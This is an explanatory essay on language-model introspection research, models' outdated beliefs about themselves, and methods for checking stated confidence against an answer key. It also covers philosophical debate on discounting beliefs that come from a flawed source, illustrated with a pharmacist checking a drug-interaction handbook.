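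In the all-caps example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what seemed to be an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before the injection could have changed any text that the model might draw conclusions from.

Across many concepts, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected thought in about 20% of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of about 0% for these models. So when they reported an injected thought, that was good evidence there was one. But they missed about four injections out of five, so their silence was very weak evidence that nothing had been injected. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

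Lindsey sets four requirements for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. And the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words.

The last requirement excludes answers that name the right concept only because that word has become the most likely one to come next. For example, if a researcher activates the concept of love and asks a model what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" for this reason. Lindsey therefore asked whether the model noticed an unexpected thought, because answering yes requires more than naming the concept. But Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence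 that models meet this requirement.

Another experiment is closer to ordinary use. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word, the model accepted it as intended. Its claim about its own intention evidently depended on an earlier internal state, not only on whether the word fitted the conversation.

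Lindsey warns that models still usually fail and that they embellish their reports. For example, Opus 4.1 added that the injected thought felt "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

### What do the models detect?

Singh and colleagues accept many of these results but doubt that they amount to introspection. They set two conditions for a convincing test. The first, *privileged access*, requires that the model be unable to succeed using only clues in its input. The second, *second-order computation*, requires that the report come from a representation of the model's state, such as "I produced this answer by guessing", and not just from the state itself.

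The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model uses such states to label a film review as positive, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. This rule could reliably detect injections without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

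Researchers have re-examined tests in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. In one test, about beliefs, the test's designers gave models evidence against something they knew, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured inside each model how strong its original belief was, sorted the results into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Gemma 3 27B predicted correctly 48% of the time and Llama 3 70B 46%.

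Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It scored 57% for Gemma and 50% for Llama. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language models, which learned the task from 30 examples while the classifier had up to 450. But it shows that the names alone are enough to do this well, so the models' success is not evidence that they can tell how strongly they believe something.

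Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, since nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases.

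Outsiders could not run this test on Lindsey's models because they have no access to the activations. Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while also reporting a thought injected at the same place, so they could distinguish the text from the injected thought to some extent. But that is a different test, and it doesn't rule out that the models detect only that something is odd.

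Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the most thorough negative result. He altered one part of a model's computation at a time and asked the model whether anything had changed. He then compared its answers with those from sham runs, in which he asked the same question but altered nothing. Across more than 78,000 measurements, none of the eight open models he tested, which had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, did better than chance (pooled AUROC 0.5007).

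The models did contain information about whether a run had been altered. A probe trained on the activations could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. A model that Ferrara finetuned to report such changes classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but it was less confident in that answer after an alteration, and this difference separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647.

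*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found something similar in a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters. The model denied that anyone had injected a concept, but signals in its middle layers indicated the injection and then weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

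It is unclear whether the model used this information. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a post about the same work, reports similar shifts after vague, mechanistically wrong and even poetic prompts about resonance and echoes. A greater readiness to say yes can't fully explain these shifts, because the model would then have said yes much more often in the control trials too. The model could also identify, to some degree, which of nine concepts Kulveit had injected. The signal gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, where perfect identification would give about 3.2.

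Defenders of introspection can therefore argue that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes this view and cites an experiment in which light finetuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, on concepts the model had not seen in that training. Singh and colleagues reply that finetuning may give a model a new mechanism for this one task rather than reveal an existing ability.

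In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated several of the experiments on a wide range of models. He found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection and generally undermine the case for it. He leaves the question open. The likeliest candidates for introspection are models whose activations only their developers can examine, and Shiller thinks it is up to those developers to show that their models are different.

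This seems a fair judgement of the open models. The evidence from Claude is stronger, mainly because a model that was guessing or sycophantic would have raised more false alarms. But even if Lindsey is right about Claude, the result may not apply to false beliefs learned from flawed training data. An injection disturbs a model while it is running, and the model may detect this because its state differs from what it would otherwise have been. A false belief from training is part of how the model normally works, so even a model that was good at detecting unusual states would probably miss it.

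### What models believe about themselves

Training can give a model accurate knowledge of itself. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and others finetuned models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly chosen ways. The models could then report those weights accurately, although the questions contained no clues to them. Plunkett's team notes that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

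Stored knowledge can be wrong, and a model's knowledge of itself is unusually likely to be out of date. Developers collect most of the training text before the model exists, so the AI systems that text describes are earlier ones.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. He left out the *system prompt*, the instructions that a chat service places before the user's message, which normally include the model's name. The models named the right family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but could not correctly name their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Someone using an ordinary chat service wouldn't notice this, because the model can repeat the name given in the system prompt.

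The models were also bad at judging their own abilities. Variengien asked them to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of how capable a model is. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, from the company's lightweight line.

He then let the models search the web and write code to test what they could do. They barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they had worked out when their training data ended and assumed they were a model released after that date. This is sensible reasoning, but it isn't introspection, since anyone who knew the date could have reasoned the same way.

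Variengien calls these quick experimental results. He tentatively suggests that models' beliefs about themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own behaviour, even though developers have trained them on millions of attempts at very hard tasks. This explanation would fit the outdated facts, but it would not explain why the models' beliefs changed so little after they ran their own tests.

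These errors run in both directions. Xia and colleagues note that models are often overconfident about particular answers, yet these models underrated their general ability. No single correction, such as taking 20 points off every favourable self-assessment, would fix both. Modest statements need checking as well. A model that says it often makes mistakes about drug interactions may have learned this from what people wrote about earlier models. If so, a pharmacist would learn nothing about the handbook from the statement.

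## Measuring stated confidence against the truth

A pharmacist can find out how far to trust a model's "90%" without knowing where the number comes from. She can collect a batch of the model's answers, check which are right, and compare the share that are right with the confidence the model stated. This works equally well whether the model examines its own state or has only learned how people sound when they are sure. The hard part is finding out which answers are right.

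### How to run the check

1. Ask the model each question and request the probability that its answer is right, using the same words every time.
2. Mark the answers against an *independent answer key*, meaning correct answers from a source that does not share the flaw in the training data.
3. Separate the questions on topics that the flaw touched from the rest, and group each set by stated confidence.
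4. In each group, compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right.

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took answers that Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash had already given and asked for confidence in them in three equivalent ways. One version asked how likely the answer was to be wrong, and the team subtracted the reply from 100%. Rewording the request changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the 80% threshold, which a pharmacist might use to decide what to look up.

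The role a model plays also affects its stated confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had three models from 2024 answer as an expert or as a layman. The models were more confident as experts but about equally accurate in both roles. A calibration result therefore holds for one model used with one set of instructions, and the pharmacist should test the instructions she will use.

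She should also list the handbook pairs before she marks anything, because if she tries enough ways of dividing the 1,000 questions, some group will look overconfident by chance. A rough list will do if she can't get an exact one, but it weakens the result. Suppose her list has 400 pairs, including all 200 from the handbook. The model is right on 140 of the handbook pairs and about 180 of the others, or 80% of the list, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 10.

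### Putting a number on the gap

A *reliability diagram* plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis against the share of answers that were right on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The model in the handbook example always states 90%, so its diagram has a single point, at 86%, just below the diagonal. If the handbook pairs and the other questions were plotted on separate diagrams, the point for the handbook pairs would be far below the diagonal, at 70%, and the point for the other questions would be on it.

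*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here all 1,000 answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 4 points.

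Taking absolute values stops overconfidence in one bin from cancelling underconfidence in another, but overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin still cancel. If the model had answered 760 of the 800 other questions correctly instead of 720, it would have been right 90% of the time overall. Its ECE would then have been zero, even though its confidence on the handbook pairs would still have been 20 points too high.

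ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Meyer and colleagues had 99 questions for each model and used ten bins with about ten answers in each, so one more right answer would change a bin's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Small differences in ECE between models mean little with so few questions.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

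Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model's expected score is best when it states the probability it assigns to being right, not a higher or lower one.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Right | Gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
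| All 1,000 | 90% | 86% | 4 points | 0.122 |
| 200 on handbook pairs | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.250 |
| 800 others | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.090 |

Someone who answered yes/no questions by tossing a coin and stated 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. On the handbook pairs, the model is right far more often than a coin toss would be, but its overconfidence cancels out the entire gain from its higher accuracy.

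### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues' imagined system, which is 60% confident in everything, would have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model can achieve this by always stating its overall accuracy. In the handbook example, that would mean stating 86% for all 1,000 answers.

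*Discrimination* is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Kumaran measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a model that always states the same number scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

The three measures give different pictures of the same 1,000 answers, depending on what confidence the model states:

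| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on everything | 4 points | 0.122 | 0.50 |
| 86% on everything | 0 points | 0.120 | 0.50 |
| 70% on handbook pairs, 90% on the rest | 0 points | 0.114 | 0.63 |

Only the model in the last row would help the pharmacist find the right part of the list, yet its ECE is no better than that of the model that states 86% throughout, and its Brier score is only slightly better. Someone choosing between these models on ECE alone would have no reason to prefer the useful one.

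Stated confidence can also be too low on average and still rank answers well. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence in a separate step after it had answered, the average was 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. Its AUROC was still 0.92. Such numbers are misleading at face value, but a user who has measured the gap can adjust them. Poor discrimination is harder to repair, because no rescaling can separate two answers that have the same confidence.

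Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on how the confidence scores are used. Good discrimination helps someone who has time to check only 50 answers choose which ones to check, but someone weighing the risk of dispensing two drugs together needs the stated confidence to be accurate.

### When the answer key is wrong

Using the handbook as the answer key would hide the model's errors on the 200 suspect pairs, although it would be convenient because the handbook lists them all. The model repeats the handbook, so it would score 200 out of 200 on these pairs. With a correct key for the other 800 questions, its total would be 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. A model that states 90% confidence would then look slightly underconfident, and its Brier score on the handbook pairs would improve from 0.25 to 0.01.

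There is a standard correction for a key that is sometimes wrong. Let a be the model's true accuracy, m the accuracy measured with the key, and e the share of the key's entries that are wrong. On a yes/no question the model's answer matches the key either when both are right or when both are wrong. If the two make their errors independently, then

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

and solving for a gives

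a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

Suppose 10% of an answer key is wrong and a model scores 82% against it. The formula gives a true accuracy of (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 90%. If the model's stated confidence was also 90%, it was well calibrated, but the key's errors made it look overconfident by 8 points.

For the handbook, e is 0.3 and m is 1, so the formula gives 0.7 / 0.4, or 175%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the assumption of independent errors must have failed. The model is wrong on exactly the pairs where the handbook is wrong. If the errors were independent, even a perfect model would match the handbook only 70% of the time. A match rate above 1 − e is therefore a warning that the model may have learned from the key or something like it.

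If a model has absorbed only some of a key's errors, the formula can give a wrong but believable answer, which is harder to notice than an impossible one. Suppose a key has errors on 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a model is truly right on 900. If the errors were independent, they would coincide on about 10 questions. If they coincide on 30 instead, the model matches the key on 860 questions, and the formula puts its accuracy at 95% rather than 90%. So the correction is safe only when there is some reason to think that the model's errors are independent of the key's, and a known common source is a reason to think they are not.

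The formula also applies only to yes/no questions. When a question has many possible answers, a wrong answer will seldom match a wrong key by chance, so measured accuracy is roughly a(1 − e). A model and a key that give the same wrong date or dose are therefore much more likely to share a source than a model and a key that both wrongly answer "yes".

Published tests contain wrong answers too. Meyer and colleagues gave models 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, and checked by hand every answer marked wrong. The official answer to one question was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam titles, but he won eight, as the model had answered. Other answers were marked wrong only because of how the model wrote a name. After the team corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's from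 88% to 91.9%. The team points out that a confident right answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence, and both models looked much better calibrated after the corrections.

MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, has similar problems. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of its questions and found the key wrong on 63 of the 69 in dispute. That is just over 1% of the questions tested, far below the handbook's 30%, but it matters for models that make few errors. If a model's true error rate is 3%, a key with 1% of its entries wrong raises the measured rate by about a third.

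Test makers do correct their answer keys. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, revised what it called "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in its factual knowledge test.

Audits like the one by Meyer and colleagues re-examine only the answers that the key marks wrong. They nearly always raise the model's score, because they can find right answers that were marked wrong but not wrong answers that were marked right. If the pharmacist used the handbook as her key, she would find no disagreements to double-check on the handbook pairs. She should also look up a random sample of the answers that agree with the key.

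Using another model to mark the answers is quick but introduces errors. In a second experiment by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 biographical claims, each with a stated confidence, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared them with Wikipedia. Claude marked 20 of them as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and overturned 15 of Claude's verdicts. In the corrected results, average confidence was 92% for supported claims and 83% for contradicted ones, but five contradicted claims are too few to show much about calibration in general.

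### How many answers to check

Suppose that the pharmacist picks 100 of the 200 handbook pairs at random and has someone look them up in sources that don't rely on the handbook. The model turns out to be right on 70. Her estimate of its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 points either way. The true figure is probably between 61% and 79%. The stated 90% is far outside that range, so bad luck in the sample is not a plausible explanation. (If she only cares about these 200 pairs, the margin is nearer 6 points, because she has already checked half of them. The 9 points apply if she wants to judge the handbook's entries in general.)

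She would learn much less from the same amount of work if she picked 100 questions at random from the full list. If the sample matched the whole list, she would find 86% right, give or take 7 points, which is a range that includes 90%. The sample would contain only about 20 handbook pairs, and the margin for those alone would be about 20 points, too wide to rule out 90% with any confidence.

Checking a model on more questions can reveal errors that repeating the same questions can't. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) describes a test of how accurately different companies run the same models. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of times it asked each question in one part of the test from 10 to 25, the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. Repetition reduces the noise from a model changing its answers, but a model that has thoroughly learned a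 false entry will give the same wrong answer all 25 times, so the pharmacist needs to check more drug pairs.

### How well recent models do

Results from early 2025 and before are now mainly of historical interest. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. They seemed well calibrated on older, easier tests such as MMLU and poorly calibrated on harder ones such as SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Much of this difference can be explained by models stating similar confidence on every question, since a model that always states about 90% will look calibrated on any test where it gets about 90% of the answers right.

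On questions the models got wrong no matter how long they reasoned, extra reasoning made them more confident, and o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 points.

Calibration varied widely by subject. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9 points on high-school biology and 48.5 points on expert-level chemistry. Models were also bad at adjusting their estimates after a poor performance. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes a study in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after a task. A Gemini model recognised fewer than one of 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14.4. People tended to lower their estimates after doing badly.

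Newer models can do much better, at least on easy questions. In Meyer and colleagues' corrected results, confidence stated alongside the answers had an ECE of about 3 points for DeepSeek Flash and 5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both models were right over 90% of the time, and high accuracy can hide overconfidence, so the low ECEs alone would be weak evidence. The AUROC scores, 0.96 and 0.94, are better evidence because a model can't get a high AUROC by stating the same number every time. It seems that stated confidence can be a good guide to correctness on trivia, even if, as Kumaran found, it is a better guide to what the model will commit to. But the two models made only 17 errors between them, so the exact scores could easily change with another set of questions.

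Answer consistency did worse in the same test. The researchers asked for three more answers to every question and scored consistency by how many matched the original, with AUROC scores of 0.77 and 0.79. All three extra answers matched the original on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. These are the steady errors that Tan and colleagues described, and newer models still make them.

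Results across many models are less encouraging. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, which presumably picks answers at random and states the true odds of being right. A reasonably accurate model can do that badly only if it is very confident in many of its wrong answers, as the handbook model is when it scores no better than a coin flip.

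Calibration can also vary with the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 56 points in those languages, compared with 43 for token probability. In English the two measures were about equally good. The difference was small on a second test, AfriXNLI, so the large gap isn't a general rule. But an ECE of 56 points means the stated numbers were close to useless on the AfriMMLU questions in African languages, and a check done only in English would have missed this.

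Many current results don't use stated probabilities at all, and instead count how often a model answers when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The best-known test of this kind comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, who work at Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company released a revised version in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its "hallucination rate" as

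wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This is usually described as the rate at which a model guesses when it doesn't know. Right answers don't enter into it.

The rates vary widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, so the newer Astra guesses more often than its predecessor.

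A model with a high guessing rate can still give reliable answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrong. That implies a guessing rate of about 57%. Similar arithmetic gives the share of wrong answers among the questions each model chose to answer, ignoring partial answers.

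| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |

The last column matters most to someone reading an answer. Fable 5.2 guesses about five times as often as Gemini 4 Carbon when it doesn't have the right answer, but its answers are only about twice as likely to be wrong, because it has the right answer more often. Its answers are also more reliable than Opus 5.5's, despite its higher guessing rate.

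When training data are flawed, many of the errors counted in the guessing rate aren't guesses. On the 200 handbook pairs, the model gives 60 wrong answers and never declines, so its guessing rate is 60 out of 60, or 100%. But it has learned an answer to each of those questions, so it has no reason to decline. Training a model to admit ignorance more often could greatly lower its guessing rate on ordinary questions without removing any of these 60 errors.

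## How far a reasoner should discount beliefs that came from a bad source

After checking a sample of the handbook pairs, the pharmacist knows that the model is right on about 70% of them, although it states 90% confidence. Philosophers have studied a similar situation, in which a person must adjust their own beliefs. They call evidence about how reliable one's beliefs or reasoning are *higher-order evidence*, and evidence about the matter itself, such as a clinical trial of two drugs, *first-order evidence*. They write confidence as a *credence* between 0 and 1, so someone who is 90% sure has a credence of 0.9.

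Many of these philosophers think that learning a belief came from a bad source should lower one's confidence in it, but they disagree about how much. A few think it shouldn't lower one's confidence at all.

### Bad evidence and impaired reasoning

Suppose a wall looks red to you, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. A white wall would look red in that light too, so the wall's appearance is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though you also have no new reason to think it isn't.

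The main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot, Aisha, who correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where pilots risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs their reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

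The philosopher Richard Feldman pointed out that after learning about the light, you can still see that your belief was a sensible response to what you knew before. Aisha can't be sure of that about her own belief, because she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. David Christensen adds that the red light undermines everyone's belief about the wall, but a colleague on the ground who made the same calculation as Aisha from the same readings has no reason to change his mind.

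In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Dorst (2020) distinguishes being reliable from being rational. Someone who trusts a textbook that turns out to be full of fabrications has rational but unreliable beliefs. Someone who believes everything an apparent crackpot predicts is irrational, even if the crackpot really can see the future.

The false handbook entries are most like the fabricated textbook, since anyone who relied on the handbook would have picked up the same errors. But a flaw in training data can also damage reasoning. If the handbook contained a false rule for predicting interactions, the model might learn the rule and apply it to pairs that aren't in the handbook, much as Krestnikov's small models learned false rules for solving mathematical problems. And while a person can stop looking at the wall and think about the light, a model can't put the handbook aside so easily, because training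 on it adjusted the same parameters that the model would use to judge it.

So news of a training flaw may well be news about both evidence and reasoning. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* points out that one consideration can be both first-order and higher-order evidence. Hedden and Dorst (2022) argue in *(Almost) all evidence is higher-order evidence* that, on standard assumptions, nearly all evidence is partly higher-order.

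The distinction still matters because the philosophical disagreement is mostly about reasoning. Hardly anyone thinks you should stay sure that the wall is red, but it is much harder to say whether Aisha should stay sure about her fuel.

### Holding firm

Tal argues in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?* that learning that a belief is probably irrational can't justify a reasoner in changing it. If she made no mistake, the news is misleading, because her evidence supports the belief. If she did make a mistake, the news is superfluous, because her evidence already required her to change her mind. Tal concludes that the news can't justify a change because she knows it is either misleading or superfluous, even though she can't tell which.

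He compares her to a traveller who has a moral duty to reach Rome and holds accurate directions that she can easily follow. Someone offers her a second set, which may describe a quicker route to Rome or may lead to a random place. The traveller shouldn't swap, even if the second set is probably good.

The comparison's main weakness is that the traveller can read her directions, while Aisha worries that she can't read hers. Tal admits this difference but thinks it affects only what is prudent. In his view, rationality requires people to believe what their evidence supports, but not to do whatever would improve their chances of believing it. A good night's sleep would improve those chances too, but nobody is irrational for missing one. He also imagines a man called Watson, who is so bad at weighing evidence that he is slightly more likely to reach the belief it supports by following a hunch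 than by weighing it. Tal thinks it still would not be rational for Watson to believe something on a hunch.

Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have both pointed out that higher-order evidence is predictably misleading for a perfect reasoner, which also supports Tal's view. Before take-off, a pilot who reasons perfectly can foresee that she will judge well if she responds correctly to her gauges, and that worrying about hypoxia could only pull her away from the conclusions they support. She therefore expects to be more accurate if she ignores the warning.

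But refusing to discount such a belief seems unreasonable in practice. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz describe Anton, an anaesthetist who correctly works out that a patient needs dose B rather than dose A. Sam, the hospital's chef, then tells him that his food contained reason-distorting mushrooms, and that doctors under their influence pick the right dose only 60% of the time. Sam is mistaken and the mushrooms were harmless, but Anton has no way of knowing that. If Anton stays certain that he has read the evidence correctly, he has to conclude that he is immune to the drug, and his only ground for thinking so is the reasoning that Sam has just called into question.

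Schwarz's diagnosis in *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* seems right. For an ideal reasoner, nothing could count as evidence against 23 × 17 = 391, because the answer could not have been different. Real people make slips, so a warning about a slip is informative for them. Schwarz adds that even an ideal reasoner should allow for error if it doesn't know that it is ideal. Declan Smithies replied that he holds much the same view. He thinks holding firm is correct by ideal standards, but non-ideal reasoners should often set the suspect evidence aside.

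Schoenfield similarly distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you need to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to make is to leave at 10.

Tal's argument therefore gives someone who relies on a fallible reasoner little reason to want that reasoner to hold firm. He grants that higher-order evidence is often a better guide than we are to what our evidence supports. He also sets aside news that carries ordinary evidence about the matter. The discovery that 30% of the handbook's entries are wrong is ordinary evidence about every entry in it, so his argument doesn't cover beliefs that rest on those entries.

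### Accepting a mismatch

Some philosophers try to respect both kinds of evidence by applying each to a different belief. On this view, known as *level-splitting*, Anton should stay highly confident that dose B is right, because his medical evidence supports it. He should also believe, because of what Sam told him, that his evidence probably doesn't justify so much confidence.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio gives one of the main arguments for this view. Suppose we adopt the rule "believe what your evidence supports, unless you have reason to doubt your reasoning". Someone could also have reason to doubt that they applied this rule correctly, so it would need a further exception, and so on. If we have to stop at a rule that doubt can't override, we might as well stop at the first one, "believe what your evidence supports".

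Horowitz objects that level-splitting permits absurd reasoning. Suppose a pilot believes she has enough fuel and also believes that her evidence doesn't support this. She would have to think she reached the truth by luck. If hypoxia made her stick to her belief, she should even be glad of it, since without it she would have weighed her evidence properly and been wrong. In Tal's version of another of Horowitz's cases, a detective has a suspect arrested on evidence that she herself considers misleading. A level-splitter could also score all her own answers as correct and conclude that nothing was ever wrong with her reasoning. This is called bootstrapping, and a system can't legitimately check itself this way.

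These consequences seem bad enough to reject a general policy of level-splitting, although some small mismatches are hard to avoid. Suppose Anton lowers his credence in dose B to 0.6. If his evidence does favour B, then 0.6 is the right credence. If it favours A, the right credence in B is 0.4. So Anton knows that his credence may be too high and can't be too low. If he is 60% sure that the evidence favours B, the average of the credences that might be right is

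0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52,

which is below the 0.6 he actually has. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch as rational because it does not lead to the same absurdities.

A larger split between a model's confidence in a belief and its trust in the belief's source would also be useless to a listener. If a model told a pharmacist that it was 90% confident two drugs were safe together, but that its source for this was unreliable, the pharmacist would not know what level of confidence to act on.

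### Matching confidence to reliability

The third approach starts from the fact that we trust a thermometer's reading no more than we trust the thermometer. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, Roger White asks whether we should treat our own beliefs the same way. He discusses, without fully endorsing, the rule that if I conclude something is true, my credence in it should equal how reliable I expected to be on the question beforehand.

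"Expected" allows for uncertainty. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be 50% or 70% reliable should use the average, 60%. "Beforehand" means she must estimate her reliability without relying on the conclusion in question. Otherwise Anton could argue that the right dose is B and he chose B, so he must be reliable.

White's rule gives sensible results for the cases so far. Anton's credence in dose B drops to 0.6, and Aisha's credence that she has enough fuel drops to 0.5.

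Sliwa and Horowitz object that the rule is too lenient on bad reasoning. Anton's colleague Anna looks at the same medical evidence, misreads it and concludes that dose A is right. Sam tells her about the mushrooms too. Under White's rule, Anna should have a credence of 0.6 in dose A, and once she does, she is just as rational as Anton. The problem is even clearer without the mushrooms. Suppose someone has no reason to doubt herself, and her evidence supports a claim to degree 0.8. If she misjudges the evidence for the first time in her life and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false, she is still rational under White's rule.

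They propose a rule called *Evidential Calibration*. It keeps White's number but attaches it to the answer that the evidence favours, whichever answer the reasoner chose. Under this rule, both Anton and Anna should have a credence of 0.6 in dose B, but only Anton does.

This seems a fairer verdict on the two doctors, but it doesn't help Anna much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, she believes that the evidence favours A, and she can't learn otherwise from Sam's confession. She has no way to work out that 0.6 belongs to B.

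With Anton's expected reliability fixed at 60%, Sliwa and Horowitz's rule gives the same answer whether the medical evidence supports dose B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. They consider the further worry that stronger evidence should be discounted less, but are sceptical of it. A mathematical proof gives the strongest support there is, yet someone who learns that she was drugged while working through a long proof should doubt the result as much as anything else she concluded that day.

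Evidential Calibration is a standard for judging, from the outside, whether a reasoner has done everything right, while White's rule is one that a reasoner could follow. They agree for many of the handbook pairs, because the handbook entry was the model's only evidence and the model repeated it. They would differ if accurate leaflets had outweighed a false entry and the model had still repeated the entry. White's rule would then require the model to discount its wrong answer, while Evidential Calibration would require it to switch to the right one.

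### Roush's rule

White's rule ignores how confident the reasoner was in the conclusion. Roush's *Second Guessing* takes that confidence into account. Her example is a witness who saw a murder at close range and has a credence of 0.95 that John did it. The witness then learns of research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush derives what the new credence should be from principles that most philosophers of probability already accept.

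Let A be the claim, C(A) the reasoner's credence in it, and P an objective probability, which one would normally estimate from a frequency.

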